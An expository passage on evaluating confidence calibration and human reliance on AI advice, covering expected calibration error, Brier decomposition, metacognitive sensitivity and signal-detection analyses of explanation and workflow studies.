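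## Measuring calibration when the classifier gives a confidence score

The people who answered the law-school questions saw the AI's confidence beside each answer, yet most of their shortfall came from following the AI in the wrong cases. The scores may have been poor, with wrong answers also scoring high, or people may have used the scores poorly. An evaluator needs different data to check each possibility.

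### Three probabilities that can be calibrated

Suppose a classifier shows a radiologist the advice "tumour, 80%". The evaluator can check the calibration of three probabilities:

| Probability | Example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's score | The 80% on the screen | Scores and true answers for many cases, but no participants |
| The person's belief about the advice | "This label has a 70% chance of being right" | A stated probability for each piece of advice, and whether the advice was right |
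| The person's final probability | "There is a 70% chance of a tumour" | A stated probability for each case after the advice, and the true answer |

When there are only two possible answers, a person's probability that the AI's label is right determines their probability for each answer. A radiologist who gives a "clear" label a 70% chance of being right is giving a tumour a 30% chance. But one set of probabilities can be calibrated when the other isn't. Suppose a radiologist gives every label an 80% chance of being right. The AI uses its two labels equally often, and its "tumour" labels are right 70% of the time and its "clear" labels 90%. The radiologist's belief about the advice is calibrated, because 80% of all labels are right. But the radiologist's tumour probabilities are too high, at 80% for scans labelled "tumour", of which 70% show one, and 20% for scans labelled "clear", of which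 10% do.

Evaluators often ask people to rate their confidence instead of giving a probability. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 on average, and in the AI's answers at 3.41. Evaluators can use such ratings to test whether people are more confident when an answer is right, but not to measure calibration, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

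### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Take again an AI that labels 100 cases and gets 80 right, and suppose that it gives each label one of three scores:

| Score | Labels | Right | Share right | Score minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | +10 points |
| 80% | 40 | 30 | 75% | +5 points |
| 95% | 40 | 40 | 100% | −5 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct classifications against the confidence score. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Here the points for 60% and 80% are below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident at those scores, and the point for 95% is above it.

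Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|s_k - r_k|$$

Here n is the number of cases in a group, N is the total number of cases, s is the average score in the group, and r is the share of the group's cases that the classifier got right. For the table, ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 6 percentage points.

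Real scores take many values, so the evaluator has to group them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. Ten bins of equal width keep the three scores in the table apart, but five bins put 80% and 95% together. The average score in that bin is 87.5%, and 70 of its 80 labels are right, which is also 87.5%. The errors at the two scores cancel, so ECE falls from 6 points to 2 for the same classifier. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, note that ECE can underestimate the true error and that it ignores direction, so it can't separate overconfidence from underconfidence.

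Small samples usually make the expected calibration error (ECE) too high. If a bin holds ten labels with a perfectly calibrated score of 80%, the share of correct labels will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, just by chance. With 100 labels, the average difference is about 3 points. An evaluator can estimate how much of the ECE is due to chance by simulating outcomes, treating each score as the true probability that the label is correct, and calculating the ECE of the simulated data.

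### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If all the cases in a group have the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k - r_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(r_k - \bar r)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar r\,(1-\bar r)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

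where r̄ is the overall share right. The calibration part measures the gaps between score and share right. Resolution measures how much the share right varies between scores, and it lowers the total because such variation is useful. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, here the AI's accuracy. For the table, the three parts are 0.004, 0.035 and 0.160, so the Brier score is 0.129.

The split shows that recalibration would help little. Replacing the three scores with 50%, 75% and 100% would reduce the calibration part to zero but lower the Brier score only to 0.125. A forecaster who always says 80% is also perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and gets a Brier score of 0.160.

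Without the split, Brier scores can mislead when two classifiers differ in accuracy. An AI that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% has a Brier score of 0.048. That is much better than 0.129, but a person can't use its confidence scores to find its mistakes.

Evaluators can apply the same tools to people. For a belief about the advice, s is the person's stated chance that the label is right. For a final probability, s is the person's stated chance that the scan contains a tumour, and r is the share of scans that contain one.

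### Beliefs should match accuracy, but choices should not

If labels with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time, a person who knows nothing more should believe that each such label has an 80% chance of being right. This doesn't mean the person should accept only 80% of these labels. User B accepted 80% of them without distinguishing right labels from wrong ones, and got 68 of 100 cases right. Accepting every label would have gotten 80 right.

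The person should accept a label when its calibrated score is above a threshold and reject it otherwise. With two possible answers, equally bad errors and no other information, the threshold is 50%. Like the ideal criterion, it depends on how bad each error is and on the person's own evidence. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should report any scan with a tumour probability above 1/11, or about 9%.

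People's own evidence varies from case to case, so even ideal users don't accept all or none of the labels at a given score. The table shows how often they would accept advice at each score, with equal costs and independent errors:

| Calibrated score | Acceptance that mirrors the score | Ideal, no own evidence | Ideal, unaided d′ = 1 | Ideal, unaided d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 68% | 62% |
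| 70% | 70% | 100% | 83% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 94% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 99% | 94% |

The ideal curve gets closer to the score as the person's ability rises, because someone who always knew the right answer would agree with exactly 80% of the labels scored 80%. A person whose acceptance rate matches the score could therefore be an excellent judge or someone who accepts at random. Plotting right and wrong advice separately distinguishes the two. At a score of 80%, the ideal user with a d′ of 2 accepts 95% of right labels and 38% of wrong ones, while the random user accepts 80% of both.

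### Reading an acceptance curve

To summarize a person's acceptance curve in two numbers, an evaluator can fit

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{accept}) = b\,[\operatorname{logit}(s) - m]$$

where the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The location m, converted back to a probability, is the score at which the person accepts half the labels. The slope b is how strongly acceptance depends on the score.

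If a person accepts labels at a rate equal to the score, their location is 50% and their slope is 1. An ideal user also has a location of 50%, with a slope of about 2 if their d′ is 1 and about 1.2 if it is 2. A slope near zero means that the person ignores the score. A location of 80% means that the person rejects most labels scored at 70%, which is too strict for any of these users when there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally bad. If the score is poorly calibrated, the evaluator should first replace it with the share of labels that are correct at that score. Otherwise, someone who has learned to discount an overconfident AI will seem too reluctant to accept its advice.

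*Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that participants learned through repeated experience to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence. Its model describes each person by baseline trust and sensitivity to confidence, which correspond roughly to a curve's location and slope, and updates both after every trial. Pooling early and late trials would therefore mix different curves.

### Metacognitive sensitivity

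A confidence score can't help much if right and wrong answers get similar scores. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates an agent's own right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists call the original judgment type 1 and the judgment of its correctness type 2. The usual measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), with the agent's confidence as the evidence that its answer is right. The AUC is 0.81 for the 100 labels in the table, and recalibrating the scores doesn't change it because the labels stay in the same order.

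ECE can be lower for the less useful of two models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares a model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time with a model that is right 80% of the time. The second model reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first model has an ECE of zero and the second has an ECE of 16 points, but users can work out which answers to reject only from the second model's confidence.

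Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated the effect of low sensitivity on a language model that withholds low-confidence answers. The model is well calibrated, gets 25% of answers wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of them, and the share becomes negligible only at an AUC of about 0.95. A person who accepts only high-scoring answers faces the same trade-off.

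Some designers replace the number with a phrase such as "high confidence", which requires another criterion. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) shows that the best setting for that criterion depends on the goal. Take an unbiased classifier with a d′ of 2, which is right 84% of the time. If the goal is to label right answers "high" and wrong answers "low" as often as possible, it should always report high confidence, because every answer is more likely right than wrong. If "high" should mean at least an 80% chance of being right, about two-thirds of its answers qualify, and 93% of those are right. The second rule is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

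### Meta-d′

A weakness of type 2 AUC as a measure of self-knowledge is that it also depends on how good the agent is at the task. For someone who makes perfect use of their evidence when rating their confidence, type 2 AUC is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when d′ is 2.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the actual d′, and it equals 1 if the person's confidence reflects all the evidence behind their answer. If the person with a d′ of 2 had an AUC of only 0.66, their meta-d′ would be 1 and their M-ratio 0.5.

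In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) measured both for three 2025 language models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" was missing. It rated its confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. The estimates are unusually precise because each task used 10,000 to 20,000 sentences. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence ratings left some evidence unused.

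AUC mostly rose with the models' d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9). In one comparison, Mistral judging speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUC than DeepSeek judging sentiment. AUC is more relevant to a person deciding whether to accept an answer, because it describes how well the scores separate right from wrong answers, whatever the reason. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer, who needs to know whether to improve the model's answers or its confidence scores.

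Meta-d′ applies only to choices between two alternatives, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes. An open question such as "Who wrote this novel?" doesn't offer such a choice, and Cacioli shows that applying the method to it anyway pushes the M-ratio toward 1 regardless of the model. He instead divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. This ratio is 0.27 for the 100 labels in the table, and ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 across four small open models answering trivia questions. Confidence was most informative in the least accurate model and least informative in the most accurate one, but accuracy did not predict the ranking on a second set of questions.

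### A less accurate AI that helped people more

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether an AI's metacognitive sensitivity matters to the people it advises. They showed 110 online participants three-second animations of moving dots in four colours, with 150 dots in one colour and 100 in each of the others. Participants chose the most common colour and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, could revise their answer, and were shown the correct answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

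Li and Steyvers also derived a formula for the best possible result. The person should follow the AI whenever its chance of being right, given its score, is higher than their own. If the person's accuracy is h on every case and the AI's is θ, the final accuracy is

$$h\,[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)] + \theta\,[1-\Phi(r)], \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

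where d is the distance between the AI's average confidence for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on the logit scale. The first term covers the cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers those where they follow a right AI. The last column below applies the formula to each group's unaided accuracy:

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People alone | People with AI | Formula |
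|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, people did better when its confidence scores better separated its correct answers from its errors (a higher AUC). The 55% accurate AI was about as accurate as the participants, but it helped them significantly more than the three 66% accurate AIs with lower AUCs. Its scores marked nearly all its errors, so people could use their own answers in those cases.

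The groups came close to the formula's predictions, and the first group slightly exceeded its prediction. The formula assumes that people are equally sure of every answer, but people have some idea when they are right, so they can do better than it predicts. The groups also made better use of the scores than people in the earlier dots experiments, where graded cues made no credible difference. This may be because a scale from 0 to 100 is easier to use than the earlier cues, which were unfamiliar numbers such as 2.14.

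An AUC of 0.99 is far above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in the literature to be typical for language models on factual questions. But the formula predicts that AUC has a large effect within that range too. For someone who is right 55% of the time, a 56% accurate AI with an AUC of 0.85 would be as helpful as a 66% accurate AI with an AUC of 0.70. A higher AUC has no advantage if the person knows almost nothing about the task, because they should then follow the AI whatever its confidence score.

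In a companion study, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers applied a more general version of the formula, which lets the person's confidence vary, to existing data on noisy photographs. A computer rule chose whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, had the higher calibrated confidence. The predicted and simulated accuracies correlated at 0.92. Reversing the roles gave a similar result, so people who know when they are right also make better partners for an AI. The study tests the mathematics but not human behaviour, since no participant saw any advice.

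### Confidence scores from current language models

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to get a confidence score from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. The researchers asked each model 100 trivia questions and kept 99. DeepSeek got 91% of those right and Sonnet got 92%.

| Source of the score | DeepSeek: ECE | DeepSeek: AUC | Sonnet: ECE | Sonnet: AUC |
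|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 2.9 points | 0.96 | 4.8 points | 0.94 |
| Chance of being right, asked afterwards | 13.3 points | 0.92 | 7.5 points | 0.96 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 6.4 points | 0.77 | 14.4 points | 0.79 |

DeepSeek's two stated scores differed much more in calibration than in sensitivity. When asked afterwards, the model gave its answers an average 78% chance of being right, so ECE was more than four times as high as for its other stated score, but AUC was only slightly lower. Agreement between repeated answers was the weakest guide to whether an answer was right for both models. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further answers repeated the mistake.

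The wording of the question also affected the confidence scores. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent words, 4% to 9% of the scores crossed an 80% threshold. A person who accepts every answer scored above 80% would have changed those decisions only because the wording changed.

An AUC of 0.96 would nearly remove the trade-off that Yona and colleagues describe. But their argument concerns rare facts, and trivia questions are easier. The AUC is also based on only nine errors. If DeepSeek had been highly confident in one more of them, its AUC could have fallen by as much as 0.11.

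Marking errors can make a model look overconfident. An automatic check first put the two models' accuracy at 86% and 88%, which was too low because it rejected right answers written in an unexpected form. The scorer in earlier versions of Cacioli's paper failed to recognize 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Correcting it moved one model from first to third of four in how informative its confidence was. Evaluators should check by hand any answer that the model gave with high confidence and the scorer marked as wrong.

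These tests also cover only single answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures like ECE miss many failures of AI agents, which repeatedly have to decide whether to act, check a result or ask for help.

### What people think language models know

A model's internal confidence, even when accurate, helps people only if it is communicated to them. Steyvers and colleagues compared the confidence of three language models, calculated from the probabilities they assign to words, with readers' confidence in the models' answers. In the first experiment, 122 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence.

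| Model and questions | Model's AUC | People's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones with a d′ of about 1 standard deviation, while people's confidence in those answers gave a d′ of about 0.3. People's confidence was also much less well calibrated than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models.

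Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected the models' usual performance would have seemed overconfident even if that expectation was reasonable. The choice of questions doesn't affect the difference in AUC in the same way, because raising all of a person's estimates equally leaves their order unchanged.

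In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the trials where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and AUC both improved.

Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to correct an answer they doubted. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An evaluator who measured only final accuracy would have missed the improvement in participants' beliefs.

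### Scores that fit the person's own confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). Suppose an AI gives each of 100 scans a 60% chance of showing a tumour, and 60 of them do. The radiologist leans toward a tumour in 50 of the scans, but only 20 of those have one. Of the 50 where the radiologist leans against a tumour, 40 have one. The score is calibrated across the 100 scans, but the best strategy is to report a tumour whenever the radiologist leans against one and no tumour otherwise, which gives 70 right answers. No sensible radiologist would do that, and reporting a tumour every time gives only 60.

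The problem cannot arise if the AI's confidence and the person's are aligned, meaning that the chance of a tumour never falls when either rises and the other doesn't fall. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule, which is 40 percentage points in the example.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their guess. Three groups of about 100 people had the same AI, which was calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by making the visible cards unrepresentative in different ways:

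| Visible cards | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Representative of the pile | 0.06 | 5.5 points |
| Biased away from the AI's estimate | 0.10 | 9.0 points |
| Biased toward the AI's estimate | 0.20 | 3.6 points |

The worst-aligned group had the lowest measured ECE, so ECE would not have revealed the poor alignment. When participants first guessed the pile's majority colour wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups were an estimated 15 percentage points or more likelier to end up with the right answer.

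That difference may not come from alignment alone, because the groups also saw different cards. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its cards were biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's. For this group, the researchers adjusted the AI's scores separately for each level of human confidence, a method called multicalibration, which reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Participants chose the majority colour about 2 percentage points more often, but the evidence for an improvement was strong only when their first guess was already right. Alignment therefore seems to help, but the effect in this comparison is small.

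Alignment might also make an AI easier to learn to use. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that under perfect alignment, the best strategy is to use one threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of the person's own confidence. In the card game, with four levels of human confidence and 13 AI scores, a player would need to learn four thresholds instead of the best choice in 52 situations.

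The researchers tested this on data from the card game and from four other tasks, such as judging whether a text is sarcastic. Algorithms that looked for thresholds learned faster than one that treated every situation separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was predicting income from census data, where the chance of a positive outcome did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. All the learners were algorithms, so it is an open question whether people would also learn faster.

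## Testing whether an explanation or a different workflow helps

Designers can try to improve how people use a classifier by changing what it displays, such as by adding explanations, or by changing how people and the AI divide the work. Either change can help people tell right advice from wrong, alter how readily they accept advice, or both. Final accuracy can't separate these effects, so researchers have to report how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, with and without the change.

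### Two ways to gain the same accuracy

Suppose people accept 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. Interface X makes them readier to accept any advice, while interface Y makes them better at telling right advice from wrong:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c | Accuracy, AI 80% right | Accuracy, AI 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 66.0% | 62.0% |
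| Interface X | 80% | 62.5% | 0.52 | −0.58 | 71.5% | 63.0% |
| Interface Y | 75.3% | 43.6% | 0.85 | −0.26 | 71.5% | 67.7% |

Interfaces X and Y both raise accuracy by 5.5 points when the AI is 80% accurate. If the cases become harder and the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, X's gain nearly disappears, but Y's does not.

In general, suppose a change raises acceptance of right advice by x points and acceptance of wrong advice by y points. If the AI's accuracy is a and there are two possible answers, final accuracy changes by

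$$\Delta = a\,x - (1-a)\,y$$

If an explanation or a different workflow raises acceptance of right advice by x points and of wrong advice by y points, its effect on people's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. With an 80% accurate AI, people's accuracy rises if y is less than four times x, so it can rise even when discrimination gets worse. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the special case of people who can't tell right advice from wrong. For them x equals y, and each extra point of acceptance adds 2a − 1 points of accuracy, where a is the AI's accuracy. With this AI, that is 0.6 points.

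Schoeffer and colleagues also reanalysed earlier trials. One compared static with interactive explanations, using an AI that was right about 67% of the time. Another used an AI that was right 57% of the time and compared no explanation with explanations that highlighted either task-relevant or gendered features. Their percentages give these values:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c | Accuracy |
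|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static explanation | 85% | 87% | −0.10 | −1.10 | 61.5% |
| Interactive explanation | 86% | 92% | −0.30 | −1.23 | 60.7% |
| No explanation | 67% | 50% | 0.43 | −0.22 | 59.5% |
| Task-relevant features | 66% | 55% | 0.28 | −0.26 | 56.9% |
| Gendered features | 63% | 48% | 0.37 | −0.14 | 58.0% |

None of the explanations improved discrimination in the second trial, and the first trial had no comparison group without an explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues describe participants in the first trial as over-relying because they accepted more than 85% of the advice from an AI that was right 67% of the time. But these participants could not tell right advice from wrong, and they would have gained about six points by accepting all of it.

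### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

A preregistered trial on used cars shows the same problem in more detail. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the listings in the experiment. All participants saw the model's overall verdict. Half also saw the verdicts it gave from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, and half of each group read written explanations. The acceptance rates give:

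| What participants saw | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

Accuracy was five points higher with the richest display than with the plainest, but even the best group did worse than the model alone. The criterion fell by 0.25, nearly four times the standard error of that difference if the judgments are independent. Discrimination rose by 0.07, a change about half the size of its own standard error. Nearly all the measurable change was therefore in willingness to accept advice.

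When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. When they conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the model was right equally often in both situations, which meant that agreement was no evidence that its advice was right.

Participants couldn't discover this because they never learned whether an answer was right. Two assessments that agree are often more reliable than two that conflict, so a person who accepts more advice after seeing agreement may be applying a sensible rule in an experiment designed so that the rule fails. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show whether people would use disagreement as a warning if it did predict errors. The experiment also included only 16 listings that the model got wrong, so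 the acceptance rates for wrong advice may not hold for other errors.

Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

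People followed the prediction significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

The result fits a pure shift in criterion as well as it fits a loss of discrimination caused by the explanations. Following a 70% accurate model more often should raise accuracy, but only slightly. If acceptance rose by five points for right and wrong predictions alike, accuracy would rise by only two points, and the standard error of the difference between two groups of this size is about 1.6 points.

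Marusich and colleagues report no effect on "confidence calibration" either. They measured how steeply accuracy rose with confidence ratings from 1 to 7, which is closer to metacognitive sensitivity than to calibration.

Some interventions have done better. Mishra and colleagues cite the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which highlighting influential words led people to adopt more correct advice without adopting more incorrect advice. This means discrimination improved, though d′ started close to zero. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain each prediction was. Unlike a fluent argument, which can accompany any answer, an uncertainty display varies from case to case in a way related to the AI's errors.

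The evidence for forced reflection, which makes people think before they can accept an answer, is harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues cite findings that it reduces acceptance of wrong advice but takes more effort. A stricter criterion alone would also reduce acceptance of wrong advice, because people would accept less advice of any kind. The findings are therefore evidence of better judgment only if people still accept correct advice.

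### When a lower criterion is a bias

A shift in criterion isn't necessarily a fault. In Benk and Miller's experiment on finding themes in sets of words, recommendations lowered c without significantly changing accuracy or d′, an effect they call a "hidden bias". The drop was smallest with a plain recommendation (0.19) and largest when an explanation came with it (0.34).

However, the group without AI was far from neutral, with a c of +1.16 in the statistical model. If that is close to the group's average, someone with a d′ of 1 would report only 25% of the themes that were present and 5% of those that were absent. Lowering c by 0.34 would raise these rates to 37% and 9%. If half the word sets contain the theme and both errors are equally bad, this change moves this person closer to the best criterion and raises their accuracy from 60% to 64%.

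Whether the lower criterion is better depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the ideal threshold for someone who checks AI text for errors. For the word sets, it becomes

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{absent})}{\Pr(\text{present})} \cdot \frac{V_{\text{CR}} + C_{\text{FA}}}{V_{\text{H}} + C_{\text{M}}}$$

where V is the value of a correct rejection or a hit, and C is the cost of a false alarm or a miss. For a person with a d′ of 1, c equals the logarithm of β. A c of 1.16 is therefore ideal if the second fraction is 3.2, meaning that a right answer matters about three times as much when the theme is absent. A c of 0.82 is ideal if the fraction is 2.3. Either could be reasonable for a forensic analyst who fears accusing the wrong person, so an evaluator has to fix the stakes before calling the shift a bias.

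Base rates matter in the same way. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments in which people with AI predictions had little or no bias when matching and non-matching pairs were equally common. Leaning toward "match" is sensible when most pairs match, and people had a considerable bias in that direction when non-matching pairs were rare, although the researchers had not told them how common such pairs were.

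The lower criterion in the word task could come from people who give the AI's two answers equal weight. With a 70% accurate AI, someone with a d′ of 1 should move the criterion by 0.85, down after "theme" and up after "no theme". The two moves cancel in the overall c if the person starts with a neutral criterion, but not if the person starts at 1.16. Someone starting at 1.16 already says "no" almost every time after "no theme", so the upward move changes few answers, while the downward move changes many. The overall c falls by 0.31 to 0.85, a drop within the range that Benk and Miller observed.

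Using the recommendations this way would also raise d′ by about 0.3, but Benk and Miller found no significant increase, which counts against this explanation. The standard error for the differences in c was 0.06, which implies about 0.12 for d′, so the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of 0.2. Calculating c separately after "theme" and "no theme" would show directly whether people responded to the two answers differently.

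Individual scores are also crude, because each person judged only ten word sets in the test, five that contained the theme and five that did not. With the log-linear correction, one more "present" answer to a set that contains the theme can lower c by 0.23 to 0.35. The average shifts between groups therefore amount to no more than about one changed answer in ten.

Benk and Miller argue that experts are just as susceptible to the shift in criterion as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not the criterion, c. This conclusion needs more evidence, because the result shows only that people who knew more about the task had, on average, similar criteria to those who knew less. To test susceptibility, an evaluator has to check whether recommendations moved the criterion equally far in both groups.

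Benk and Miller also suggest that recommendations discourage people from improving their own judgment. Discrimination rose between training and test in every group, but it rose most among people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. They also spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation, so extra practice with the evidence could explain their larger improvement.

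### Telling users about the aid's own bias

An aid also has a criterion, which its designers can choose. An aid that searches for naval mines, for instance, usually has a low criterion because missing a mine is so dangerous, so it gives many false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling users about an aid's response bias helps.

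Seventy people looked for mines in sonar images of the seafloor, half of which contained one. The aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It was right in 83% of images throughout and had a d′ of about 2, but the researchers changed its criterion between blocks of 100 images:

| | Mines the aid found | False alarms by the aid | Aid's c | Users' c, not told | Users' c, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
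| Stricter setting | 78% | 12% | +0.20 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| More lenient setting | 90% | 24% | −0.29 | 1.01 | 1.09 |

Users who did not know about the change became more willing to report a mine when the aid reported one. Users told about the false-alarm rate kept almost the same criterion and trusted the aid more. The information did not affect their d′.

Ideally, a user's overall criterion would stay steady here. When the aid becomes more lenient, a box is weaker evidence of a mine, and no box is stronger evidence that there is no mine. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a user with an unaided d′ of 3 should raise the criterion from −0.62 to −0.44 after a box, and from +0.46 to +0.68 when there is no box. These stricter criteria almost exactly offset the aid's extra boxes, so the user's overall c stays within 0.01 of zero under both settings. By this standard, the informed users adjusted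 better.

The benefit is small, though, since the information changed the shift in c by only 0.08. It also left a larger problem untouched. An overall c of about 1.1 is very strict for a task in which missing a mine is the worse error. At that criterion, someone with a d′ of 3 would miss about a third of the mines and almost never give a false alarm. (Some of the recorded misses may have been clicks in the wrong place.)

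The aid did not improve performance either. Participants judged 84% of images correctly in their second block without it, and 81% and 82% with it. The wording of the instructions may have limited the information's effect. If the alternatives in the published script are in matching order, the researchers told users of the more lenient aid that it might detect fewer mines, when it detected more.

### Replacing advice with a second person

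An organisation can remove the need for people to judge advice, rather than trying to improve how they judge it. The hybrid confirmation tree, the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues compared with advice, does this. A second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides only when the first person and the AI disagree.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree on ten datasets by pairing up answers that people had given without AI, and compared its accuracy with that of people who saw the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Its advantage ranged from 0.3 points for beer reviews to 6.6 for hotel reviews, and in four of the ten datasets the 95% interval included zero.

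The averages for disagreements show where the advantage comes from. A tie-breaker who sides with the AI has in effect accepted its answer, so the same two measures apply to both procedures:

| In disagreements | Takes the AI's answer when it is right | Takes the AI's answer when it is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| Tie-breaker who does not | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

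Discrimination is nearly the same, but the criterion differs by almost one standard deviation. The person and the AI were both right in 56% of cases, only the AI was right in 21%, and only the person was right in 13%. Given these shares, advised people would be right in 73.5% of cases and the tree in 77.0%. If advised people kept their d′ of 0.43 but had the tie-breakers' criterion, meaning they were as willing to accept advice, they would be right in 76.7% of cases, which would close about nine-tenths of the gap.

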